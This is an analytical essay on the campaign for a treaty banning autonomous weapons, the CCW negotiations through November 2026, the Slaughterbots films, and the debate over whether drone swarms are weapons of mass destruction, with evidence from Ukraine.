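# Autonomous weapons campaigners and the case that drone swarms are a catastrophic AI risk

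## The campaigns against autonomous weapons and the UN treaty talks

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Newspapers often call such weapons "killer robots", but the argument discussed here is mainly about small, cheap flying drones. A coalition of human-rights and disarmament groups has campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons since 2013, and states have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014.

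The campaigners broadly agree on the treaty they want but give different reasons for it. Most argue, on the basis of the laws of war and human dignity, that no machine should decide to kill a person. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also argue that cheap armed drones able to choose their own victims would let a handful of people kill enormous numbers. They say such drones should therefore count as "weapons of mass destruction", a term that usually covers nuclear, chemical and biological arms.

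### What counts as autonomous

The useful test of whether a weapon is autonomous is who picks the individual target. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches a video feed, chooses a target and steers towards it. Many newer drones add terminal guidance, where software takes over after the pilot has chosen the target and steers the last stretch of the flight, when jamming tends to cut the radio link. With an autonomous weapon, the operator supplies only an area and a description, such as any vehicle of a certain shape or any person inside a certain zone, and sensors and software determine which object or person to strike and when. A cruise missile flies hundreds of kilometres without a pilot, but it is not autonomous in this sense because a person chose its target.

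The line between weapons whose targets a person chooses and weapons that select their own is unclear in practice. If a drone under terminal guidance loses sight of the truck its pilot marked and locks on to the truck beside it, software has chosen the target. Some older weapons also strike without a person choosing the target, such as landmines and the guns that ships have carried since the 1980s to fire automatically at incoming missiles. A definition broad enough to cover future drones will usually cover some of these weapons too, which is one reason campaigners pair a broad definition with much narrower bans.

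Diplomats have been negotiating over autonomous weapons for years, and the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) drafts the text. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally covers a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts left a phrase about the scope of the definition in square brackets, which mark words still in dispute, and made every agreed passage conditional on agreement about the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* uses a different test, which is whether each attack needs separate human authorisation. The two tests can give different results when, for example, an officer approves twenty strikes with one click, which counts as human intervention but not as separate authorisation of each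 attack.

Governments have reasons to care about such details, because a state can support a narrowly defined ban and still build nearly everything it has planned. For years, British military doctrine called a machine "autonomous" only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon came close to doing. China has proposed banning only "unacceptable" systems, which include weapons that nobody can switch off once launched.

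### Who campaigns, and on what grounds

A group of non-governmental organisations formed Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York in October 2012 and launched it publicly in London the following April. Human Rights Watch coordinated it in the early years. Several founders had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and they drew on that experience to build a broad coalition pressing for one clear prohibition. The coalition now has more than 250 member organisations.

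The campaign's legal case starts from the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. The campaign doubts that software can make these judgments in the confusion of a real battlefield, where a man with a rifle may be surrendering. It also raises the problem of accountability, because if a machine kills the wrong people in a way that neither its programmer nor its commander foresaw, it may be impossible to convict anyone. The campaign's third theme, "digital dehumanisation", is moral. A weapon that picks out people by sensor data treats them as patterns to match, and the campaign holds that this wrongs them even when the match is correct. Better recognition software would therefore weaken the argument about distinguishing civilians but not the moral one.

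The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, shares much of this reasoning and has more influence with defence ministries. It called for new binding rules in 2021. During the November 2026 conference, it urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to stop delaying if people are to keep "meaningful human control" over when weapons strike.

Human Rights Watch recruited Russell in 2013, when the campaign needed people who understood the technology. He is a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, and in 2015 he addressed the diplomats in Geneva as an invited expert. That July, FLI published an open letter that Russell helped to write and that several thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and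 explicitly exempted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Its argument differed from the lawyers'. The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so they would become cheap, reach the black market, and end up with terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The letter outlined most of what FLI and Russell later said about mass destruction.

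Stop Killer Robots seems mostly to leave that argument to FLI and Russell. The list of issues on its website, which appears alongside *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, includes race, gender, digital dehumanisation and legal, moral and humanitarian risks, but has no heading for mass destruction. A website menu is weak evidence, but the campaign's public statements support the same conclusion. When states renewed the Geneva talks in 2021, Stop Killer Robots complained that they had failed to draw "clear legal and moral lines" around human control. The separation is not strict, though, since in 2017 the campaign hosted the Geneva premiere of *Slaughterbots*, FLI's short film about drones that hunt people.

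The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not lead with mass destruction when it addresses diplomats. In its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), FLI's chair, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, said that the weapons were "killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors". Of these two concerns, only proliferation bears on mass destruction.

### The treaty they want

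The proposal has two tiers, and its most influential version is the ICRC's 2021 position. The upper tier would ban autonomous weapons that target people, by design or in practice, and systems whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has endorsed both bans. The lower tier would regulate all other autonomous weapons. A system that attacks only missiles or tanks, for example, would stay legal, but with limits on where and for how long it operates, and with a human supervisor able to step in.

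The ban on targeting people is the part that matters for the mass-destruction argument, because it would outlaw the drones that Russell and FLI fear. It would still allow the missile-defence guns that navies would never give up. Its weak point is the phrase "in practice". A drone that targets vehicles such as tanks also kills the people inside them, so negotiators would have to say when an attack on an object becomes an attack on a person.

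Opponents reply that existing law is enough. Commanders must already distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use, and the United States has argued in past sessions that more precise, more automated weapons could spare civilians. This partly answers the claim that no law governs autonomous weapons, though careful campaigners don't make that claim. It does much less to answer the worry about accountability, because a duty on commanders does little when no commander could have foreseen what the weapon would do.

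### How one state can stop a treaty

The talks take place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 states have joined. States add separate protocols to it on particular weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, and campaigners cite it as proof that a ban can come in time. The CCW has not banned a weapon since. Its only later protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing explosives left behind after a war.

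States held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Progress since has been slow, largely because the CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a decision passes only if nobody objects. Many international bodies let a majority settle at least questions of procedure, but the CCW does not, as Løvold (2026) explained in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* shortly before the November conference. Løvold cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into a requirement, and that this gives great leverage to anyone willing to withhold agreement.

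In the week before the conference, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two routine CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, unless the other states restricted when observers could speak. It was targeting the European Union, which attends as an observer and had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* records that at an earlier round of the expert group's talks, Russia and the United States objected even to naming human control as a critical issue for discussion. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's three-year mandate, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that diplomats were unsure of any agreement. The group adopted a report by consensus that day, as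 its chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a UN transcript. Three weeks later, a Washington Post investigation, summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), reported that American and Russian negotiators had removed provisions on ethics and oversight from the draft.

### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. The fullest account of the week is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments deserve somewhat less weight, but news reports confirm the main events.

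Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so delegates met informally to get around the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, but a clear majority of states backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

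The majority then gradually gave ground on the wording. By Thursday evening every operative part of its proposal was in square brackets. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone there could explain, which would mainly restate existing law. During the night the majority gave up that phrase for "protocol", then for an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

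At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty. Russia still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and there had been rumours among delegates that its team had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The conference adopted this version before dawn.

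States are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The expert group will continue the work and report in 2028, and the same veto will apply at every session until then. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that rules drawn up under the decision could be obligatory or optional.

The choice of the verb "elaborate" matters less than it may seem, because states had already used it in 2021, when they told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", with the proviso that this should not prejudge the instrument's nature (CCW, 2025). The task has therefore grown over five years from possible measures, to elements of an instrument, to the instrument itself. This progress gave Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, some grounds for calling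 the outcome a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). But states remain where they were in 2023 on the question the campaigners care about most, which is whether the rules will be law.

### Who opposed binding rules

Press reports disagreed about which countries opposed binding rules, and the CCW takes no votes that could settle the question. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a report from the AFP agency, has the shortest list. It says about 100 countries supported binding rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the big arms producers against them. The Guardian's list, which Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays, adds South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as countries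 that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet the same account says European and NATO states expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, which is hard to reconcile with the list. In Politico's reporting, which Stanciuc summarises, two EU diplomats named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. Politico placed France and Germany somewhere in between, with France wanting a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts and Germany an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

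Politico's version is probably the most accurate, since it explains how other reporters could place France and Germany on either side. Both of the longer lists describe Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as reluctant, and that seems fairly well established.

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering in bad faith, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Løvold is harsher on Washington and says both powers chipped away at the text. The accounts are compatible, because the United States worked to weaken the mandate and Russia would not accept even the weak version until the majority had cut it further. American policy outside the talks also suggests little interest in limits, since in October the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Washington did say that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over these weapons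 that same week.

According to the Guardian, China and Iran were open to a protocol. China has defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that being open to a protocol may have meant conceding little.

On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that some of them softened their position in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing. Stop Killer Robots claims that 130 countries worldwide support a binding instrument and only about a dozen oppose it. The CCW has fewer than 130 members, so the count must include states with no seat in the negotiations. Some of these states resent their exclusion, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair about it.

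### Leaving Geneva

Several campaigners have lost patience with the CCW. Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had asked Norway and others to prepare a parallel process like those that produced the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In both cases, willing governments left the consensus forum, wrote the treaty among themselves and invited the rest to join. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that 15 months is enough for such a process.

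The UN General Assembly offers another way round the veto, because it decides by vote. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, the Assembly adopted it within a week by a large majority. The Assembly's December 2024 vote on autonomous weapons looked promising, with 166 states in favour of holding consultations in New York and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States joined the opponents when the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a new resolution in 2025. But a vote for consultations commits a government to little, and some of the 166 would hesitate over a treaty that limited their own arsenals.

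One objection is that such a treaty would bind few of the states that matter. Russia, the United States and China never joined the landmine treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Defenders of the landmine model answer that a ban also restrains states outside it, because it stigmatises the weapon, cuts off the trade in it and complicates cooperation with allies that have joined. Events partly supported this argument for about two decades, when exports of mines nearly stopped and even the United States largely gave up using them. The war in Ukraine has weakened it. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale, the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the treaty. A stigma that members abandon when they feel threatened offers little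 protection against autonomous weapons, which armies expect to need in their next war.

How much this objection weakens the case for a treaty depends on which harm the treaty is meant to prevent. A treaty without Russia and the United States would do little soon to change how their forces fight. But FLI and Russell worry at least as much about cheap drones spreading to militias, terrorists and small dictatorships. A treaty among a hundred states could help limit that spread by closing off factories, exports and components, provided that producers outside the treaty did not supply the market instead.

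## The Slaughterbots films and the claim that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Russell and FLI brought their argument about mass killing to the public with the short film *Slaughterbots*, which FLI released on 13 November 2017. It opens with a product launch, where the head of a fictional company demonstrates a palm-sized drone that flies at a mannequin and blows open its skull. He tells the audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order of his drones can kill half a city. Later, unknown attackers use the drones to murder members of Congress and then student activists chosen for what they posted online.

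Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he thought of making a film because officials kept misunderstanding him. A senior Pentagon official had assured him "with a straight face" that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the Terminator films, but that was not Russell's concern. He wrote a one-page outline, a British production company turned it into a script and added the salesman, and FLI funded the film. Every drone on screen is computer-generated. Common Dreams (2017) reported that the film premiered in Geneva to win support for a global ban. Russell appears at the end to say that the window to act "is closing fast".

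The sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out on 30 November 2021, two weeks before the previous CCW review conference. It depicts attacks on civilians in a world where any group that wants autonomous weapons can get them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a more specific request than it had with the first film, because it now backed the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, asked FLI's readers to sign an Amnesty International petition and announced a panel with Russell, Tegmark, the coordinator of Stop Killer Robots and an ICRC representative. In FLI's press release *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), Tegmark called such drones "cheap weapons of mass destruction".

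### The scalability argument

Russell has made the same argument in interviews since 2017, at greatest length in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), a podcast. Its steps are these:

1. A weapon that selects and attacks people by itself does not need a human operator for each unit.
2. The number of people its owner can kill therefore depends on how many units he buys, and hardly at all on how many people he employs.
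3. Factories can make small armed drones cheaply and in very large numbers.
4. A weapon with which very few people can kill very many is a weapon of mass destruction.
5. So anti-personnel autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction once somebody mass-produces them.

Russell's favourite comparison is with Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because software can repeat a task as many times as the hardware allows. Once software makes the decision to kill, he told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want". He puts the number of Kalashnikovs in private hands at 75 million, but rifles do not scale in this way because each one needs somebody to carry it to the victim and be willing to fire.

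The second step is not fully justified, because somebody still has to store, charge, transport and launch the drones. Russell himself has heard of crews of up to fifteen for a single large military drone. Small drones need much less attention, so the crew would plausibly grow far more slowly than the fleet, but nobody has demonstrated this with a hundred thousand of them. Unlike the film, Russell also limits the argument to large swarms. He told Crowder that an attacker with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, and that autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands.

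The technical claim has proved more accurate than the arms-control community's early forecasts. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell recalled that campaigners used to say such weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". A Lawfare essay independently reached a similar view from a rough estimate that mass production would not be difficult.

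### What each death would cost

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, put numbers on the argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He supposes that mass production brings the price down to $100 a drone. If half of the drones kill someone, each death takes two drones and costs $200, and he doubles this to $400 to allow for delivery. A hundred thousand deaths would then cost $40 million. For comparison, he cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. A warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after a development programme that costs billions. By this reckoning drones would kill about as cheaply as a nuclear weapon and would cost far less to develop. (The salesman in the film was more optimistic still. At $400 a death, his $25 million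 would kill about 62,000 people, which is half of a fairly small city.)

Aguirre's inputs are guesses about near-future technology, so the table tries different ones. It keeps his doubling for delivery but lowers the success rate to one in twenty. The last row also raises the price to $500, roughly what a small armed drone costs today according to Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who restated the mass-destruction argument in July 2026.

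| Price per drone | Share that kill someone | Cost per death | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| $100 | 5% | $4,000 | 2 million | $400 million |
| $500 | 5% | $20,000 | 2 million | $2 billion |

The result depends mostly on the success rate. Aguirre's price may be wrong by a factor of five or ten, but his success rate could be wrong by much more, because it has to account for defences, walls, bad weather, faulty software and drones that chase the same victim. He also treats the rate as constant, but it would fall during the attack as people ran indoors, whereas a nuclear explosion kills many of its victims before they can react.

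At 5%, matching the San Francisco strike would take four million drones and $800 million. That is more than a warhead costs, so the claim that drones are equally cost-effective would be wrong. A government could still afford the drones, since $800 million is less than a nuclear weapons programme costs and Ukraine already builds millions of small drones a year. A terrorist group could not plausibly do it.

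### Range, warning and shelter

The most detailed case for a low success rate came from a commenter under Aguirre's post, who had written sceptically about the subject before. The commenter pointed out that drones costing about $100 had a range of only about 100 metres, while consumer models with a range of one to eight kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Drones spreading out from a single point at 20 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to cover a radius of ten kilometres. By then the noise of the first explosions and messages on people's phones would have warned everyone else. Most people are inside a building or vehicle at any moment, and the drones would soon run out of power.

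Aguirre replied that this was speculation, that it assumed defences would improve while the attacker's technology did not, and that having to protect every public place would itself be a heavy burden. The commenter answered that both sides' technology would improve. Neither had data, but the point about range is a valid objection to Aguirre's total, which assumes that a $100 drone can cross a city. In 2020, drones that cheap could not fly that far.

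Choussat disputes the point about shelter, arguing that drones can already navigate inside buildings. He expects most deaths to come after the first attack, when survivors are too afraid to go out for food or medical help and relief workers cannot get in. If he is right, the success rate per drone would be a poor guide to the death toll. But his scenario is much less tested than the one Aguirre priced, and it assumes that a government would fail for weeks to clear the drones from its streets.

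Readers of the forum version of Choussat's essay, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, asked why an attacker who does not care whom he kills would use drones when older and cheaper means exist. One commenter noted that $500 for each victim is expensive compared with bombing a city or destroying the infrastructure its residents need to survive. Choussat answers that a state could control a swarm better than gas or germs, which makes the swarm a more credible threat, and that other countries would struggle to cut off the supply of parts.

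### Selective killing and the term "mass destruction"

Aguirre gives a different answer, that drones can select their victims. He grants that this could let a responsible army spare children and the wounded, or attack only the leaders of an armed group. But he thinks it also makes drones much more likely to be used than other weapons of mass destruction. Drones leave buildings standing, while a nuclear strike ruins territory the attacker may want. People who would be reluctant to kill a whole city may also be more willing to kill those they have convinced themselves deserve it, and the software could identify these targets by uniform, ethnic group or name. Russell adds in the Future of Life Institute podcast that a large swarm could control a city the size of New York by killing a small fraction of its people and staying in place.

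Aguirre counts drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear, chemical and biological arms, because he defines the category by how few people it takes to use such a weapon. One objection is that weapons of mass destruction are by nature indiscriminate, whereas drones can select their targets. Aguirre replies that a germ engineered to attack only people with certain genes would surely still count, and would probably alarm us more. He also notes that chemical and biological weapons, like drones, don't destroy buildings. Both replies seem right, but they show only that the term is loose enough to include drones.

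Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, reaches a similar conclusion by a nearly opposite route. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a paper for a US Air Force research centre, reports that the American government alone has used 20 definitions of the term. He therefore asks why people set these weapons apart from conventional ones, and he tests swarms against three reasons:

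- **Degree of harm.** Swarms can pass, because their owner can always add more drones.
- **Moral objection.** A swarm whose operators choose the targets is no worse than any other long-range weapon. A swarm that both moves and selects targets by itself does qualify, because current software cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers.
- **Method of action.** Swarms fail, because they kill with ordinary explosives and bullets and not with disease, poison or radiation.

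Kallenborn concludes that only "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms" are weapons of mass destruction. He defines a swarm as drones that share information and adjust to one another, and distinguishes it from drones that people merely launch together. Russell's argument does not strictly require that communication, because it depends on the number of operators.

Kallenborn and Aguirre give conflicting reasons for calling autonomous swarms weapons of mass destruction, so a campaigner cannot easily rely on both. Kallenborn applies the label because the swarms cannot discriminate, and he accepts that better technology might one day remove that reason. Aguirre expects discrimination to improve and fears the weapons more because of it. Aguirre's argument is more durable because better software would not undermine it.

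Kallenborn also claims less about scale. In the podcast he accepted that a million drones might match the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 but not the largest hydrogen bombs, and in his paper he rates swarms a poor strategic deterrent because so many kinds of defence exist. He wants the label "weapon of mass destruction" mainly for its legal uses. For example, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, and he would extend it to swarms.

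### Scharre's critique and the replies

The film's best-known critic is Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He earlier led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he called the film effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He did not deny that the technology exists, but he objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes in full: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He judged these assumptions to range from questionable to "completely fanciful".

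Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and their FLI colleague Ariel Conn replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and called the hope that an unregulated arms race would make people safer "at best, wishful thinking". Scharre gave a conciliatory answer in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He thought the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how politics and institutions would respond to it.

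Events so far support Scharre on whether governments would build such weapons. Choussat, who shares Russell's fears, conceded to his forum readers that countries able to mass-produce indiscriminate killer drones have not done so, because armies want weapons that can tell friend from enemy. But Russell's worry was always partly about commerce. By 2021 a Turkish company was advertising a small drone, the Kargu, with face recognition and autonomous attack, and Russell observed that no comparable firms sell chemical or biological weapons.

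Scharre's argument about defence was weaker. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down and jam small drones, and that even chicken wire would defeat those in the film. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm, and that defensive drones would have to be stationed everywhere an attacker might strike. Eight years later, *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report from Scharre's own think tank, CNAS, came closer to Russell's view. It warned that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces in a war over Taiwan and found "no silver bullet". In June 2026 an officer named Ross, from the American military's counter-drone task force, told CTC Sentinel (2026) that equipment was the last line of defence and that his team preferred to attack the drone's pilot first, an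 approach that works less well against a weapon without a pilot.

But a defence that is inadequate for military purposes can still undermine Aguirre's estimate. Kallenborn remarks that bodyguards who shoot down 19 of 20 drones have failed completely if the last one kills the head of state. Against mass killing, however, partial protection still saves lives. If walls, nets and jammers together stopped nine out of ten drones that would otherwise succeed, Aguirre's 50% success rate would fall to 5%, and killing the same number of people would cost ten times as much. Barriers such as chicken wire would have to be put up beforehand, though, and Choussat doubts that any city could cover itself.

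The argument about leaks to terrorists depends on how many drones they could obtain. Russell calls it naive to think that manufacturers could make millions of these devices and only well-disciplined Western armies would ever have them, given how widely the Kalashnikov has spread. Kallenborn agrees about small quadcopters but expects complex swarms, with larger vehicles and heavier weapons, to remain limited to the more advanced states. The comparison with rifles is also imperfect, because a stolen rifle is useful by itself and a militia can build up an arsenal gradually, whereas a weapon of mass destruction of the kind Aguirre describes requires hundreds of thousands of working drones in the same place on the same day. A few hundred stolen drones would allow a terrible attack, but on a scale closer to that of past terrorist attacks.

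Terrorists have shown interest in using drones. Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul, by Kallenborn's count, and in January 2018 attackers sent 13 home-made drones against Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it stopped all 13. Scharre cited the Syrian attack in his answer to FLI and predicted more like it, on a larger scale and eventually with true swarming. But he thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach a scale that deserved the term "weapons of mass destruction".

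By 2021 Russell was saying something similar. He told the FLI podcast that terrorists would probably build such weapons by the tens, and that a typical attack might kill ten times as many people as the 50 to 100 killed by a truck bomb in a crowded market. Wiping out a city or an ethnic group, he said, would require large-scale manufacturing. Aguirre likewise told his commenter that he worried far more about smaller states than about terrorist organisations when it came to attacks with more than a thousand deaths. Viewers were most alarmed by the part of the film in which nobody knows who is behind the killings, but its makers see the greatest danger of mass death elsewhere. Their remaining dispute with Scharre is over whether states will mass-produce these weapons and whom they will sell them to.

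### Would a ban stop terrorists?

Scharre's last objection was that a treaty would not stop terrorists from building crude robotic weapons at home. TIME's essay *The world must keep 'killer robots' from forever changing how we fight*, from the same year, added that despots still use chemical weapons despite worldwide condemnation, and that the worst outcome would be a treaty that disarmed only the law-abiding.

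Russell argues that although the recipes for chemical weapons are public and some of the chemistry is within reach of a school laboratory, nobody mass-produces them because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires companies to find out who is ordering large amounts of the ingredients and why. Syria had to set up shell companies to get its materials. He proposes that drone manufacturers similarly check their customers and report large orders. He concedes that this would not stop someone from making a few dozen weapons.

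Syria's record partly supports Scharre. The government kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but the treaty did make large stocks hard to build and hide. If the danger lies in hundreds of thousands of drones rather than dozens, a treaty that limits only quantity would still prevent most of the harm, and Scharre's point about home-made weapons, though true, is irrelevant.

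The comparison fails because farmers, film crews and armies all buy drones in bulk, while few honest customers want hundreds of tons of a nerve-agent ingredient. Choussat sees no obvious point at which to intervene, and he cites the failure of sanctions to keep ordinary computer chips out of Russian weapons. Russell himself said in the podcast that inspecting the software was a "non-starter", because a drone's owner could make it autonomous by changing the code. He suggested that inspectors count control stations instead, since someone with millions of drones and five stations plainly does not intend people to pilot them. Another difference, according to Kallenborn, is that armies gave up chemical weapons partly because they found them of little use, since the gas was apt to blow back over their own troops.

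In 2021 Russell proposed, as a fallback, banning only autonomous weapons below a certain size, which would let the major powers keep their tanks and submarines. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set a precedent by banning explosive projectiles under 400 grams while allowing artillery shells. One advantage of a size limit is that inspectors can weigh a drone more easily than they can read its code. The major powers would have given up little in 2021, when their most valued weapons were large, but they would give up much more now that small drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine.

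## What the war in Ukraine shows about autonomous drones and swarms

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of these predictions, because both armies build small armed drones in enormous numbers and put AI in some of them. As of late 2026, a person still chooses the target in nearly all of their attacks. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be fighting at once within a few years.

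### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. The drone sends that video and receives commands by radio, and a jammer near the target drowns out the commands with noise. The link is weakest just before impact, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to the jammer. Both armies also jam satellite navigation.

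One way round this is a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools as it flies, which no jammer can affect. But each cable-guided drone still occupies one operator, as Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out. The other way is to put a small computer on board so that the drone can operate without the link. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which has repeatedly been found in the wreckage of Russian drones, costs a few hundred dollars.

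The armies turned to autonomy mainly to beat jammers, and needing fewer pilots was a side effect. The side effect is what matters for Russell's argument, because a drone that can operate without a radio link doesn't need a pilot's full attention either.

### What software does at each stage of an attack

Navigation is the drones' most automated task. A person picks the destination and loads aerial images of the route, and the computer compares them with the camera's view to keep the drone on course. The method is less reliable where shelling has changed the landscape.

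Engineers train detection software on pictures of likely targets. Tanks and howitzers are fairly easy to recognise because little else looks like them. But both armies now drive to the front in ordinary cars and vans, and Calibre Defence doubts that a drone could tell these from civilian traffic without seeing uniformed soldiers get in.

Humans still normally choose the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that machine vision has worked at scale only after an operator has chosen what to hit. An earlier assessment, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, also found that AI drones still needed an operator to identify the target. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, says that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids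 fully autonomous operation but that the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. It is therefore unclear how far the ministry's rule restrains experiments.

Terminal guidance now routinely steers the drone through its final approach, and the warhead usually explodes on contact, with no further decision to strike. A pilot who notices a child beside a targeted truck can call off the attack only if the radio link still works, and it often does not. Human control therefore tends to end some seconds before impact, even when a person has picked the target.

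### Hit rates and costs

The most useful figures on AI guidance come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones have a success rate of 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it, and that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. The second claim largely repeats the first, because a 10 to 20% success rate means five to ten drones per hit. CSIS does not fly drones, so the figures presumably come from Ukrainians who make or use drones and have reason to be optimistic.

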